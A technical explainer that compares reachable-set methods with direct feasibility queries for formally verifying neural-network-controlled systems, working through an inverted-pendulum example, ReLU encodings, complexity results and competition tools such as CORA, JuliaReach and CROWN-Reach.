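# Reachable Sets or Direct Feasibility Queries: Two Ways to Verify Neural-Network-Controlled Systems

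## What is being verified, and the terms both methods use

A neural-network-controlled system is a dynamical system in which a neural network computes the control input at each time step from the current state. The system may be a car, an aircraft, or a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Engineers usually train the network to imitate an expert controller, or use reinforcement learning. The result often behaves well in simulation, but simulation covers only the starting states that someone tried. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling as widespread in industry because it scales, but adds that it cannot provide a formal guarantee. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee by proving mathematically that no trajectory from a given set of starting states breaks a stated requirement.

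Two methods can produce such a proof. One computes a set that contains every state the system can reach and compares it with the unsafe states. The other uses a solver to check whether the system's equations can hold together with the claim that some trajectory ends in an unsafe state. Both methods use the same model, the same few properties and mostly the same algebra.

### The closed loop, with a pendulum as the example

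Write x(t) for the state at step t, c for the controller network and f for the equations of motion. The closed loop is then

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c(x(t))).

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, used an inverted pendulum as the running example for their verifier, and it is small enough to write out. The state has two components, the angle θ between the rod and the upright position, and the angular velocity ω. With a time step of 0.1 and their values for mass, length and gravity, the loop becomes

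θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 sin θ(t) + 8 c(θ(t), ω(t))).

The sine term is gravity, which pulls the rod away from upright, and c(θ, ω) is the motor torque. The smaller of the two controllers has two hidden layers of 25 units each and imitates a standard optimal controller. The initial set contains all states with θ between 1 and 1.2 radians (roughly 57 to 69 degrees) and ω between 0 and 0.2. The property to verify is that θ never drops below −0.2167 over a horizon of 25 steps, so the rod may overshoot the upright position by at most about 12 degrees during that time.

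This is an avoid property, which means that no trajectory may enter an unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. Here the unsafe set is all states with θ < −0.2167. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the system can be in at step t, starting anywhere in the initial set. The avoid property holds exactly when R(t) does not intersect the unsafe set at any step up to the horizon. A reach property instead requires every trajectory to enter a goal set by the horizon. In another benchmark from Sidrane and colleagues, a car that starts near (9.5, −4.5) must enter a small rectangle around the origin within 10 steps.

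Reach properties are hard to check with reachable sets because different trajectories may arrive at different steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore treats "R(t) lies inside the goal at some single step" as a sufficient but not necessary condition. For example, if some of the cars are in the rectangle only at step 8 and the rest only at step 9, every car has arrived, but neither R(8) nor R(9) lies inside the goal. Reach and avoid properties also need different solver queries. A trajectory violates an avoid property if it is unsafe at even one step, so a solver can check each step separately. A trajectory violates the car's reach property only if it stays outside the rectangle at all ten steps, so the query must cover those steps together.

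A proof by either method applies only to the equations that model the machine. Sidrane and colleagues call the continuous-time and discrete-time versions of a system fundamentally different and not directly comparable. For example, a proof about the pendulum at intervals of 0.1 does not establish what the rod does between those times.

### Why verifying the network alone is not enough

Many tools verify a network in isolation. They might prove, for example, that the torque stays between −2 and 2 for every state in some box. We can learn little about the pendulum's motion from that bound. Suppose the rod is upright and at rest and the network outputs a torque of −1. By the equations above, ω is −0.8 one step later, and without further torque the rod passes −0.2167 at the fourth step. Whether it gets there depends on the next two torques, which the network computes from states that its earlier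 output helped produce. An input-output property of the network cannot capture this dependence without the equations of motion.

The feedback also compounds any slack in the bounds on the network's outputs as time advances, because those outputs influence the network's next inputs. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this as the fundamental challenge of such loops.

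### Over-approximation, soundness and completeness

Solvers built for neural networks mostly accept only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, but the pendulum's equations contain a sine. OVERT replaces the equation v = sin θ with two inequalities that keep v between a lower and an upper bound, both made of straight segments. The resulting model is an over-approximation, which means it contains all the true behaviours and possibly others. The bounds are looser when they have to cover a wider range of angles. Between 1 and 1.2 radians, a single chord lies below the sine by less than 0.005, but between 0 and 1.2 radians the gap grows to about 0.1. A loose set of states at one step covers a wider range of angles, so it also loosens the bounds at the next step.

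A feasibility query is the yes-or-no question of whether any assignment of values satisfies the initial set, the system's equations and the negation of the property. The solver returns SAT if such an assignment exists and UNSAT if none does. When the equations over-approximate the true model, an UNSAT result also holds for the true model, because the over-approximation includes all of the true model's behaviours. A SAT result may not hold, because the violation may use a value of v that the bounds allow but the sine never takes. Such a violation is called a spurious counterexample. Similarly, if an enlarged reachable set touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive because the system may still be safe.

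A method is sound if it never certifies a property that fails. It is complete if it also settles every case, so it eventually certifies every property that holds. Over-approximation preserves soundness but usually loses completeness. An approximation that is only close to the true function, such as a model fitted to data, preserves neither. Sidrane and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that replaced the dynamics with data-driven models, since finding no counterexamples in the fitted model does not prove that the original system has none.

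### Two ways to write down a ReLU

The other nonlinear part is the network, whose units here are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit forms a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(x, 0). The unit is off when x is negative and outputs 0; it is on when x is positive and outputs x unchanged. If every unit always output x, verification would reduce to a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes, and solvers handle linear programs quickly. Verification is harder because units can switch between on and off.

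Suppose a preliminary calculation has shown that x lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, following an earlier tool called MIPVerify, then describe the unit with one binary variable z, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

When z = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative x. When z = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x rules out positive x. The encoding is therefore exact. An optimisation problem that is linear except that some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program. A unit whose bounds l and u have the same sign is always on or always off, so it needs no z. The pendulum controller has 50 hidden units, so each step adds at most 50 binary variables. Writing 25 steps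 of the loop as one system of constraints, which is called unrolling, brings the total to at most 1,250, plus those added by the bounds on the sine.

The alternative is a linear relaxation, which replaces the unit with straight-line upper and lower bounds. One way to obtain it is to let z take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then describe a triangle, with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x below and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) above. For l = −1 and u = 1, an input of x = 0 gives exactly 0 in the true unit and anything from 0 to 0.5 in the relaxed one. The fastest methods keep a single line on each side. For an undecided unit, any slope between 0 and 1 is sound for the lower line, so these methods can tune the slope to tighten the bounds. Substituting these lines layer by layer yields two linear functions that enclose the network's output over the whole input set, without any search.

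Branch and bound recovers precision lost in the relaxation. It keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole problem. At each step it removes one subproblem and computes quick bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property there, it discards the subproblem. If it finds an actual violation, the property fails and the search stops. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and puts both parts back on the list. A split can cut the input set in half, or it can fix an undecided unit as on in one part and off in the other. A fixed unit is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation and the bounds can tighten, provided the bounding step uses the constraint added by the split. The property is proved once the list is empty. With k undecided units there are at most 2^k combinations, so the procedure can always finish for a ReLU network. Mixed-integer solvers follow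 a closely related strategy. Control loops are harder because their dynamics can include functions such as sine, which no finite number of splits makes linear. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound verifier of Akinwande and colleagues, therefore also splits the range of the state at intermediate time steps, which narrows the bounds on the dynamics from there on.

### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

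Deciding whether a given ReLU network can produce an output in one region from an input in another is NP-complete, a result that goes back to Katz and colleagues in 2017. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) established hardness for networks with just one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied a bound missing from the earlier argument. Because the problem is in NP, a violation, if one exists, has a short certificate, namely an input that anyone can run through the network. The problem is also NP-hard, meaning that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so a method that verified all ReLU networks in polynomial time would prove P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 24 November 2026, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in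 P ≠ NP at 96 percent.

An unrolled control loop is a deep network with few inputs. The pendulum's has two inputs, followed by 50 hidden layers over 25 steps. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single input and at most four units per layer, though it takes polynomial time with one unit per layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast relaxation can guarantee tight bounds on every network.

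*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) analyses loops in which a single ReLU network of width 4 computes the entire update, x(t+1) = N(x(t)). Deciding whether such a system can enter a target region within T steps is NP-complete if the length of the input grows with T itself, as it does when a tool unrolls the loop. If the input gives T in binary, a few digits can represent a very large number of steps, and the problem is NEXP-complete, so it provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable.

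These are worst-case results over all networks, so they don't imply that a particular controller is slow to verify. OVERT settled the pendulum problem in under two minutes in 2021. NP-completeness also doesn't imply exponential time. To draw that conclusion, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true-or-false variables, needs time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and OpenAI also published a refutation. These results don't help verifiers in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store.

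The hardness is also no reason to prefer either queries or sets. The exact smallest value of θ at every step determines whether the pendulum is safe, so computing exact bounds is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question. Computation becomes easier when the bounds are allowed to be loose, and both methods can use loose bounds.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

The designer of a verifier must choose whether to compute a reachable set or answer a yes-or-no feasibility query, how many time steps to encode together, and whether to treat each nonlinear part exactly or relax it. Discussions of the field often conflate these three choices, although nearly every combination is possible.

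Computing a reachable set and answering a direct feasibility query involve nearly the same algebra. Everett presents them as variants of one optimisation problem, where the first returns a set and the second returns "yes/no/unsure". In OVERT, both use the same constraints for the initial set and the unrolled loop. To compute a set, the solver minimises and maximises each state variable at the chosen step, which gives a box and takes four optimisations for the pendulum. To answer yes or no, OVERT drops the objective and adds the negation of the property, θ < −0.2167, as another constraint.

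Symbolic depth is the number of steps encoded together before the tool concretises the set, which means replacing the constraints with a simple explicit shape such as a box. At depth 1, the tool computes a box for the next step, discards the constraints and starts again from the box. This is fast, but the box also contains combinations of angle and velocity that no trajectory produces, and repeated boxing makes the error grow (the wrapping effect). At depth 25, a single system of constraints links the first step to the last. Reachable sets can also be computed at depths greater than 1, and OVERT computed some of its pendulum sets at depth 10. Similarly, a yes-or-no query can start from a box computed for an intermediate step instead of from the first step.

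A verification method can treat one part of the system exactly and relax another. OVERT, for example, treats the network exactly and relaxes the dynamics. CLIPPER relaxes both and then splits where the bounds are too loose.

Tools are usually classified by depth and exactness. In the paper on their tool OvertPoly, Akinwande and colleagues define propagation-based methods as those that push an initial set through the dynamics and the network, typically in an approximate shape that is easy to compute with. Combinatorial methods encode the loop as a combinatorial problem, such as a mixed-integer program, which makes them precise but slow. The 2026 paper on CLIPPER makes the same division, using the names "propagative" and "combinatorial". This classification does not determine what a tool outputs. OvertPoly is combinatorial, but it outputs a sequence of reachable sets, as does CORA, a leading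 propagative tool.

| Tool | Answer | Steps encoded together | Network | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | set | none; the set passes from step to step | relaxed | relaxed |
| OVERT, sets (2021) | set | 1, with longer blocks in places | exact | relaxed |
| OVERT, queries (2021) | yes or no | all steps up to the one in question | exact | relaxed |
| OvertPoly (2025) | set | 1 or several | exact | relaxed |
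| CLIPPER (2026) | set | 1, or several where a check fails | relaxed, then split | relaxed, then split |

CORA and OVERT's queries differ in the answer, the depth and the treatment of the network, so a difference in tightness or speed between them cannot be attributed to the question asked. The two OVERT rows make a better comparison because they differ only in the answer and the depth, although these two are not fully independent of each other.

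## The case for computing reachable sets

A tool that computes reachable sets can work one step at a time instead of reasoning about a whole trajectory at once. It starts from the initial set, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats from there. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes these methods as a natural combination of older work on computing sets for ordinary dynamical systems and on bounding neural networks in isolation. The first combinations produced very loose sets, and much of the later work tries to tighten them while keeping the step-by-step scheme.

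### The recursion

In exact form, R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains f(x, c(x)) for every x in R(t). Computing these sets exactly is intractable for a network of useful size, so a tool computes an enclosure of each one instead. One step has four parts:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current enclosure.
2. Push the state and the control input together through the equations of motion, with bounds in place of any nonlinear terms.
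3. Enclose the result in a shape that the tool can store.
4. Compare the new enclosure with the unsafe set and, for a reach property, with the goal set.

For a combined reach-avoid property, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) requires every enclosure to pass the avoid test and the last one to lie entirely inside the goal.

The whole computation is sound if each step is sound. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove this by induction. If the enclosure at step t contains R(t), then its image under the dynamics contains R(t+1), because a set's image contains the image of each of its subsets. The next enclosure contains that image, so it contains R(t+1). Their program returns PROVEN if the enclosures pass the test and UNKNOWN otherwise.

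### One step for the pendulum

Everett and colleagues compute linear bounds on the network with CROWN, an algorithm that makes its substitutions backward, from the output to the inputs. Suppose that over the pendulum's initial box, with θ in [1, 1.2] and ω in [0, 0.2], CROWN returns the following bounds (the numbers are invented, but plausible for a controller that pushes the rod back toward upright):

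−θ − 0.5ω − 0.05 ≤ c(θ, ω) ≤ −θ − 0.5ω + 0.05.

Over the same range of angles, the sine obeys

0.45θ + 0.391 ≤ sin θ ≤ 0.45θ + 0.397.

The next velocity is ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8 c(θ, ω). The torque has a positive coefficient here, so its upper bound yields the upper bound on the next velocity. (With a negative coefficient the tool would use the lower bound instead.) Substituting and rounding outward gives

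0.6ω(0) − 0.71θ(0) + 0.038 ≤ ω(1) ≤ 0.6ω(0) − 0.71θ(0) + 0.120.

A linear function over a box takes its largest value at a corner, so the tool needs no solver to finish the step. To find that value, it evaluates the function at the centre of the box and adds, for each variable, half the width times the size of the coefficient. For the upper bound, this gives −0.601 + 0.1 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.47. The same calculation for the lower bound gives −0.814. The next angle is θ + 0.1ω, which lies between 1 and 1.22. The enclosure at step 1 is the box with θ in [1, 1.22] and ω in [−0.814, −0.47], well away from the unsafe angles below −0.2167. The tool then runs CROWN again on the new box, because the old bounds hold only over the old box, and repeats the process through step 25.

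Keeping the torque as a function of the state gives much tighter bounds. Some earlier tools first computed the range of the torque, here from −1.35 to −0.95, and then allowed both extremes at every state. This bounds ω(1) between −0.912 and −0.373, an interval more than 50% wider than when the torque depends on the state. Everett and colleagues object that no ordinary controller would apply both extremes in the same state. In their 2021 test on a double integrator, a standard two-variable model of a mass pushed along a line, a method that ran CROWN separately from the dynamics had an over-approximation error of 654,556 on their scale. Substituting CROWN's linear functions into the dynamics reduced the error to 1,590 in about the same time.

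### What shape to store

The box at step 1 still includes states that no trajectory reaches, because it stores a range for each variable but doesn't record how they are related. For example, one of its corners has θ = 1.22 and ω = −0.47. But the angle can be 1.22 only if the rod started at θ = 1.2 and ω = 0.2, and from there the velocity at step 1 is at most −0.61.

A zonotope keeps the linear part of that connection. It describes a set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called generators, where each weight ranges freely between −1 and 1. The pendulum's step then becomes

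θ(1) = 1.11 + 0.1β₁ + 0.01β₂

ω(1) = −0.642 − 0.071β₁ + 0.06β₂ + 0.041β₃.

β₁ and β₂ specify where in the initial box the rod started, and β₃ accounts for the slack in the bounds. Each variable has the same range as before, but the set has only about 59 percent of the box's area, because β₁ appears in both lines and ties larger angles to faster falls in velocity. The arithmetic is this simple only because the upper and lower bounds have the same slopes, so a single number describes the gap between them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) imposes that condition on CROWN for the same reason.

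However, the description grows with each step because the slack in the bounds adds at least one generator. The tool must eventually replace several small generators with a few larger ones that cover them. This replacement, called order reduction, adds some further looseness.

Other shapes are more flexible. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the weights, so it can be curved. A Taylor model represents the state as a polynomial in the starting state, and often in time, plus an interval for the error. A star set keeps the linear expression but allows arbitrary linear inequalities to restrict the weights. This suits ReLU networks, because the boundary between a neuron's "on" and "off" states divides a star exactly into two smaller stars.

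| Shape | What it represents | What it costs | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | a separate range for each variable | two numbers per variable | immrax |
| Zonotope | linear links between variables; always convex and symmetric | one vector per generator, with regular order reduction | JuliaReach, for the network |
| Polynomial zonotope | curved and non-convex sets | extra terms for products and powers; many operations still take polynomial time | CORA |
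| Star set | any bounded convex set with flat faces | a linear program for each range; exact analysis may double the number of stars at each undecided ReLU | NNV |
| Taylor model | polynomial dependence on the start and on time, plus an error interval | the number of terms rises steeply with degree and dimension | JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, for the motion |

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round of a yearly "friendly competition" in which four of these tools took part. NNV had entered in earlier years. Most of the tools use more than one kind of shape. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the motion, and immrax has a second method that propagates polytopes.

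The mixing has a practical reason. A full cubic polynomial in a quadrotor's 12 state variables has 455 terms for each component of the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* reports that linear Taylor models become too loose when propagated directly through a network, while higher-order ones require too much computation. In every benchmark for which the competition report lists JuliaReach's settings, the tool used first order in the initial state and higher orders only in time.

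### Continuous time and smooth activations

In most of the competition benchmarks, the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its output until the next reading, while the machine moves continuously. Set computation handles this directly. The input is constant during each control period, though uncertain, so the tool only has to solve a differential equation for a set of starting states. A Taylor model does this with a polynomial in time and an error interval that is valid throughout the period. These pieces form a chain called a flowpipe, which covers the times between control steps that a discrete-time proof does not.

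A discrete-time proof can gain the same coverage, but only with more set computation. Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a discretised map. They explain that one extra set per step, enclosing the difference between the map and the true motion, would extend the guarantee to the real system at the sampling instants. A further enclosure would cover the time between those instants. Existing validated integrators, which are themselves set-based programs, compute both.

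Two correct analyses of the same benchmark can reach different answers if they use different models. In the competition's pendulum benchmark, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this with a sampled controller. The immrax team assumed that the controller reacts continuously, and in that version a pendulum that starts from the upper corner of the initial set does not reach the required range by 0.5 seconds.

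Reachable-set tools also handle smooth activation functions more easily. The quadrotor and attitude-control benchmarks use sigmoid units and the spacecraft-docking controller uses tanh, and no finite number of on-or-off variables encodes either function exactly. A bound-propagation tool needs only a straight line above the function and another below it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists sigmoid, tanh, sine, division and many other operations that its tool already supports in this way, and contrasts this with mixed-integer encodings, which are limited to piecewise-linear networks. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because a solver query can also use a relaxation of a smooth function, as OVERT does for the sine. The query is then no longer exact, but set-based tools mostly aren't exact either.

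### Long horizons, graphics processors and a visible result

The main attraction of the recursion is that the problem at step 25 is no bigger than at step 1, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the work. For the pendulum, each step deals with 50 hidden units instead of the 1,250 in the fully unrolled query.

The computation per step stays constant only while the tool limits the size of the stored shape, and limiting it makes the sets looser. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add 0-or-1 weights to the ordinary ones and can represent the reachable set of a ReLU loop exactly. The size of the exact description grows with the total number of undecided units, so the paper also relaxes some of those units to stay below a chosen complexity. Relaxing all of them tends to make the sets too loose, so the method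 picks the ones that should matter least.

Graphics processors strengthen the case for computing reachable sets. CROWN's backward pass takes about as long as one gradient computation in ordinary training, according to Li and colleagues, and a graphics processor can run it on tens of thousands of small boxes at once. CROWN-Reach uses graphics processors for the network and processor threads for the Taylor models, while immrax can run entirely on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues argue that general-purpose solvers scale poorly partly because they make little use of such parallelism. But they helped develop the tool they recommend, which also answers yes-or-no questions about whether a function stays positive over a box. The speed of graphics processors is therefore a good reason to prefer bound propagation to exact solving, but it matters much less to the choice between computing a set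 and asking for a verdict.

The last advantage is that an engineer can inspect the sets to see where the system may be at each moment and how close it comes to an unsafe state, and can use the same sets to check more than one property. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, simulations showed that the vehicle enters the goal only at the end of the 10 seconds. The JuliaReach team therefore got a tighter set by evaluating the last Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds rather than over the whole final time interval, a change that a solver's answer of "unsure" would not have suggested.

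### When the sets grow too large

The usual objection is that error can grow even when the computation per step stays constant. In the competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark, CORA's simulated trajectories look stable, but its computed set explodes over the 40 seconds. None of the four tools verified this benchmark on its full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition, but that can't explain why CORA's set grew, because the growth occurs before the condition is checked. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor benchmark only after its team made the initial set 100 times narrower in each of six variables. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool must enclose the network and the motion 500 times. CORA verified it after its team shrank the initial set to 40 percent of its width in each variable,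 and the report suggests that the frequent control steps made the sets looser.

These failures came from particular computations, not from the controllers, which all behaved well in simulation. Defenders of the approach reply that the computations can be improved in several ways. The smallest change is to refine the bounds, as CORA can do by automatically tightening its approximation of individual units. A tool can also increase the symbolic depth, as Akinwande and colleagues do when single-step boxes become too coarse, but this makes each program sent to the solver larger. The other changes are to the approximating polynomials, the size of the starting set, or the direction of time.

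#### Polynomials fitted to the whole set

Most tools for nonlinear dynamics use Taylor expansions, which are very accurate at the centre of the current set and less accurate toward its edges. Xie and Alanwar prove that for some functions this strictly limits how wide the set can be. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth at every real number, but it becomes infinite at the complex numbers iπ and −iπ, where e^(−x) = −1. A Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest such point, so if the set is centred on 0 and extends more than π to either side, adding more terms makes the enclosure worse. On the interval from −4 to 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is off by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid's values all lie between 0 and 1.

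A Chebyshev polynomial approximates the function over the whole interval instead of around its centre. At the same degree, its largest error is 0.00044. It has no width limit, although the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width of the set. The difference matters most for controllers that blend two modes with a steep sigmoid σ(x/τ). Reducing τ sharpens the switch but moves the singularities at ±iπτ closer to the centre, so the Taylor polynomial's width limit is tightest at the switching point.

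Xie and Alanwar changed only this component of the polynomial-zonotope computation, so any difference in the results comes from the polynomials. In one test, an oscillator had to keep both state variables within ±3.2 for 100 steps and finish within ±0.5. With Taylor polynomials, the enclosure blew up at step 17 and the result was UNKNOWN. With Chebyshev polynomials, the result was PROVEN. The starting set was wider than the Taylor version could handle but narrower than the Chebyshev version's limit, so the test shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

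The gains across whole families of systems were smaller. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did for a pendulum, for oscillators with a rational damping term and for sharply switched ones. The factors were 1.34 and 1.67 for two controllers of a cart with a rotating weight. Some of these ratios were 1.33 to 1.38 in earlier runs, but they fell once Xie and Alanwar gave the Taylor version better error bounds too. On the published competition problems they tried, the two versions agreed to eight digits. Chebyshev polynomials bring no gain for systems with polynomial dynamics or ReLU controllers. Xie and Alanwar trace the remaining limit to another part of the computation, which repeatedly stores leftover error in a box.

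#### Splitting the initial set

Linear bounds are tighter over smaller ranges, so a tool can tighten its estimate by splitting the initial set into pieces, running the whole recursion on each one and taking the union of the results. When Everett and colleagues split the initial set into 16 pieces in the 2021 double-integrator test, the error dropped from 1,590 to 34, with about 15 times the computation. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming had an error of 207 without splitting and took far longer than all 16 runs together.

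The difficulty is that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting each variable into four intervals makes 16 pieces for two variables and almost 17 million for twelve. In practice, people split only some of the variables. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start, and CROWN-Reach verified it by splitting only four variables, which made 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces. The pieces are independent, so the tool can process them in parallel.

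Choosing where to cut saves more work. The greedy method of Everett and colleagues first simulates random trajectories. It leaves a piece alone if its enclosure lies within the range of the simulated states at every step, because further cutting would gain little. Among the remaining pieces, it halves the one whose enclosure extends furthest beyond that range. The simulations only determine which pieces to cut, and the proof still depends on the enclosures. Another rule, from alpha-beta-CROWN, cuts the variable with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound. For the pendulum's velocity bound, the coefficients are 0.71 for the angle and 0.6 for the velocity, and both ranges are 0.2 wide, so the rule cuts the angle first.

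The number of pieces also depends on how tight each run is. For a ReLU controller of the cart with the rotating weight, JuliaReach needed 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach needed 12. Xie and Alanwar found a similar but smaller trade-off. On an initial set that one Chebyshev run could just handle, the Taylor version succeeded after a single cut, which meant three runs including the failed first attempt. For low-dimensional problems, splitting can therefore substitute for a better approximation with little extra computation. Xie and Alanwar note that every level of cutting adds computation, and that in the worst case a level doubles the number of pieces once for each variable.

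Training the controller with verification in mind reduces the need for either. The competition's navigation benchmark includes two networks of the same size for the same robot, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network but needed only 25 for the other. CORA could verify the standard network only with recursive splitting, and JuliaReach could not verify it at all. However, this approach works only if the controller can still be retrained.

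#### Working backward from the unsafe set

Sometimes a forward reachable set is too large because of its shape. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that safely passes an obstacle on one side or the other, depending on where it starts. A single convex set that contains both groups of trajectories must also contain the space between them, including the obstacle. Splitting the initial set can help, but any piece that contains starting points for both routes still has this problem.

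Rober and colleagues instead start from the obstacle and compute the states from which the controller would steer into it. If none of these is in the initial set, the robot is safe. A tool can't get this set by running the network in reverse, because a ReLU output of 0 could come from any negative input, and many weight matrices have no inverse. For linear dynamics, they first ignore the network and find a box around all the states from which some permitted control input leads into the obstacle. Then they run CROWN forward over that box to bound the controller's outputs there. Finally, they keep the states for which at least one control input within those bounds leads into the obstacle. For nonlinear dynamics, they use OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds and mixed-integer programs instead.

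Whether to overestimate or underestimate the backward set depends on its purpose. The set for an obstacle must be an overestimate, since a missed state could be a collision, while the set for a goal must be an underestimate, so that every state in it is sure to reach the goal. Everett and colleagues had computed the goal version a year earlier. Unlike forward sets, backward sets also require the user to specify in advance the region in which the system operates, because the obstacle alone doesn't determine which speeds are realistic, and a very fast vehicle could hit it from very far away.

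## The case for asking directly whether an unsafe state can be reached

Forward reachability analysis starts from the initial states, and backward analysis starts from the unsafe states. A feasibility query includes both sets as constraints, so its result doesn't depend on how closely a box or zonotope fits the states at each intermediate step.

### Bounded model checking

Engineers developed this technique for hardware and software, where they call it bounded model checking. It suits faults that appear within a few steps of the start, as many do in practice. The tool unrolls the closed loop and poses a feasibility query. For the pendulum and a violation at step n, the full program is:

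minimise 0, subject to

- 1 ≤ θ(0) ≤ 1.2 and 0 ≤ ω(0) ≤ 0.2
- θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t), for every t from 0 to n − 1
- ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.1 (2 v(t) + 8 c(t)), for the same t
- L(θ(t)) ≤ v(t) ≤ U(θ(t)), where L and U are piecewise-linear bounds on the sine
- the four ReLU inequalities for each of the 50 hidden units at each step, and the weighted sum that turns the last layer into the torque c(t)
- θ(n) ≤ −0.2167

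The objective is the constant 0, so the solver can stop at the first solution it finds. The property is violated when θ(n) < −0.2167, but mixed-integer solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the last line uses ≤. A rod that stops exactly at the limit then also counts as a violation, so an UNSAT answer still proves the property.

An UNSAT answer covers only step n, so the tool repeats the query for every n from 1 to 25. A SAT answer gives values for all the variables, including the starting state, the torque at every step and the path to the violation. The violation may be spurious, but it takes little computation to simulate the true equations from the same state and check whether θ drops below −0.2167.

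For a reach property, the last line of the query must instead place the car outside its goal rectangle at every step. A point is outside if it is left of, right of, above or below the rectangle, and binary variables can encode these four alternatives. Sidrane and colleagues use a simpler method with OVERT, looking for a single step at which no trajectory is outside the rectangle.

UNSAT answers for the first 25 steps don't rule out a violation at step 26. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend the method to unlimited horizons in two ways. The first uses an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that contains the initial set and that the system cannot leave in one step. A single-step query can therefore prove safety at every future step. The second looks for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state and so can repeat forever.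 If a lasso never visits the goal, the system isn't guaranteed to reach it. Neither method always succeeds, since the unbounded problem is undecidable in general.

### Cart-pole, pendulum and aircraft

In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues made an early attempt to verify a neural controller. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, they applied bounded model checking to a cart that balances a pole. They chose the solver iSAT3 because it directly handles the sigmoids in the controller and the sines and cosines in the equations of motion. iSAT3 keeps an interval for each variable and uses the constraints to shrink the intervals in both directions. For example, in the pendulum's equations, if θ(t+1) is at most −0.2167 and ω(t) is at least −2, then θ(t) is at most −0.0167. When the intervals stop shrinking, the solver splits one of them and tries each part. If an interval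 becomes empty, that part contains no solution, and the solver records the reason to avoid similar dead ends.

The plain translation hardly worked. Each 20-millisecond control step contained ten smaller integration steps, which produced more than 400 constraints. Within a 15-minute limit, iSAT3 handled three control steps for a simple property, needing 11 minutes for the third, and only two for a harder property. The solver spent much of its effort repeatedly updating the intervals of intermediate results in an unhelpful order.

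Scheibler and colleagues then added special functions to the solver that compute the next state and the controller's force directly, leaving only five visible variables per step. Checking the simple property over 500 steps, or ten seconds of motion, now took 75 seconds. But this check mostly needed deductions forward from the initial states, which is close to computing reachable sets with intervals, so the result supports direct queries less than it might seem to. The harder property also needed deductions backward from the unsafe states, through a network whose nested exponentials are difficult to invert, and its longest test covered ten steps. They concluded that only short horizons and very basic safety properties were feasible.

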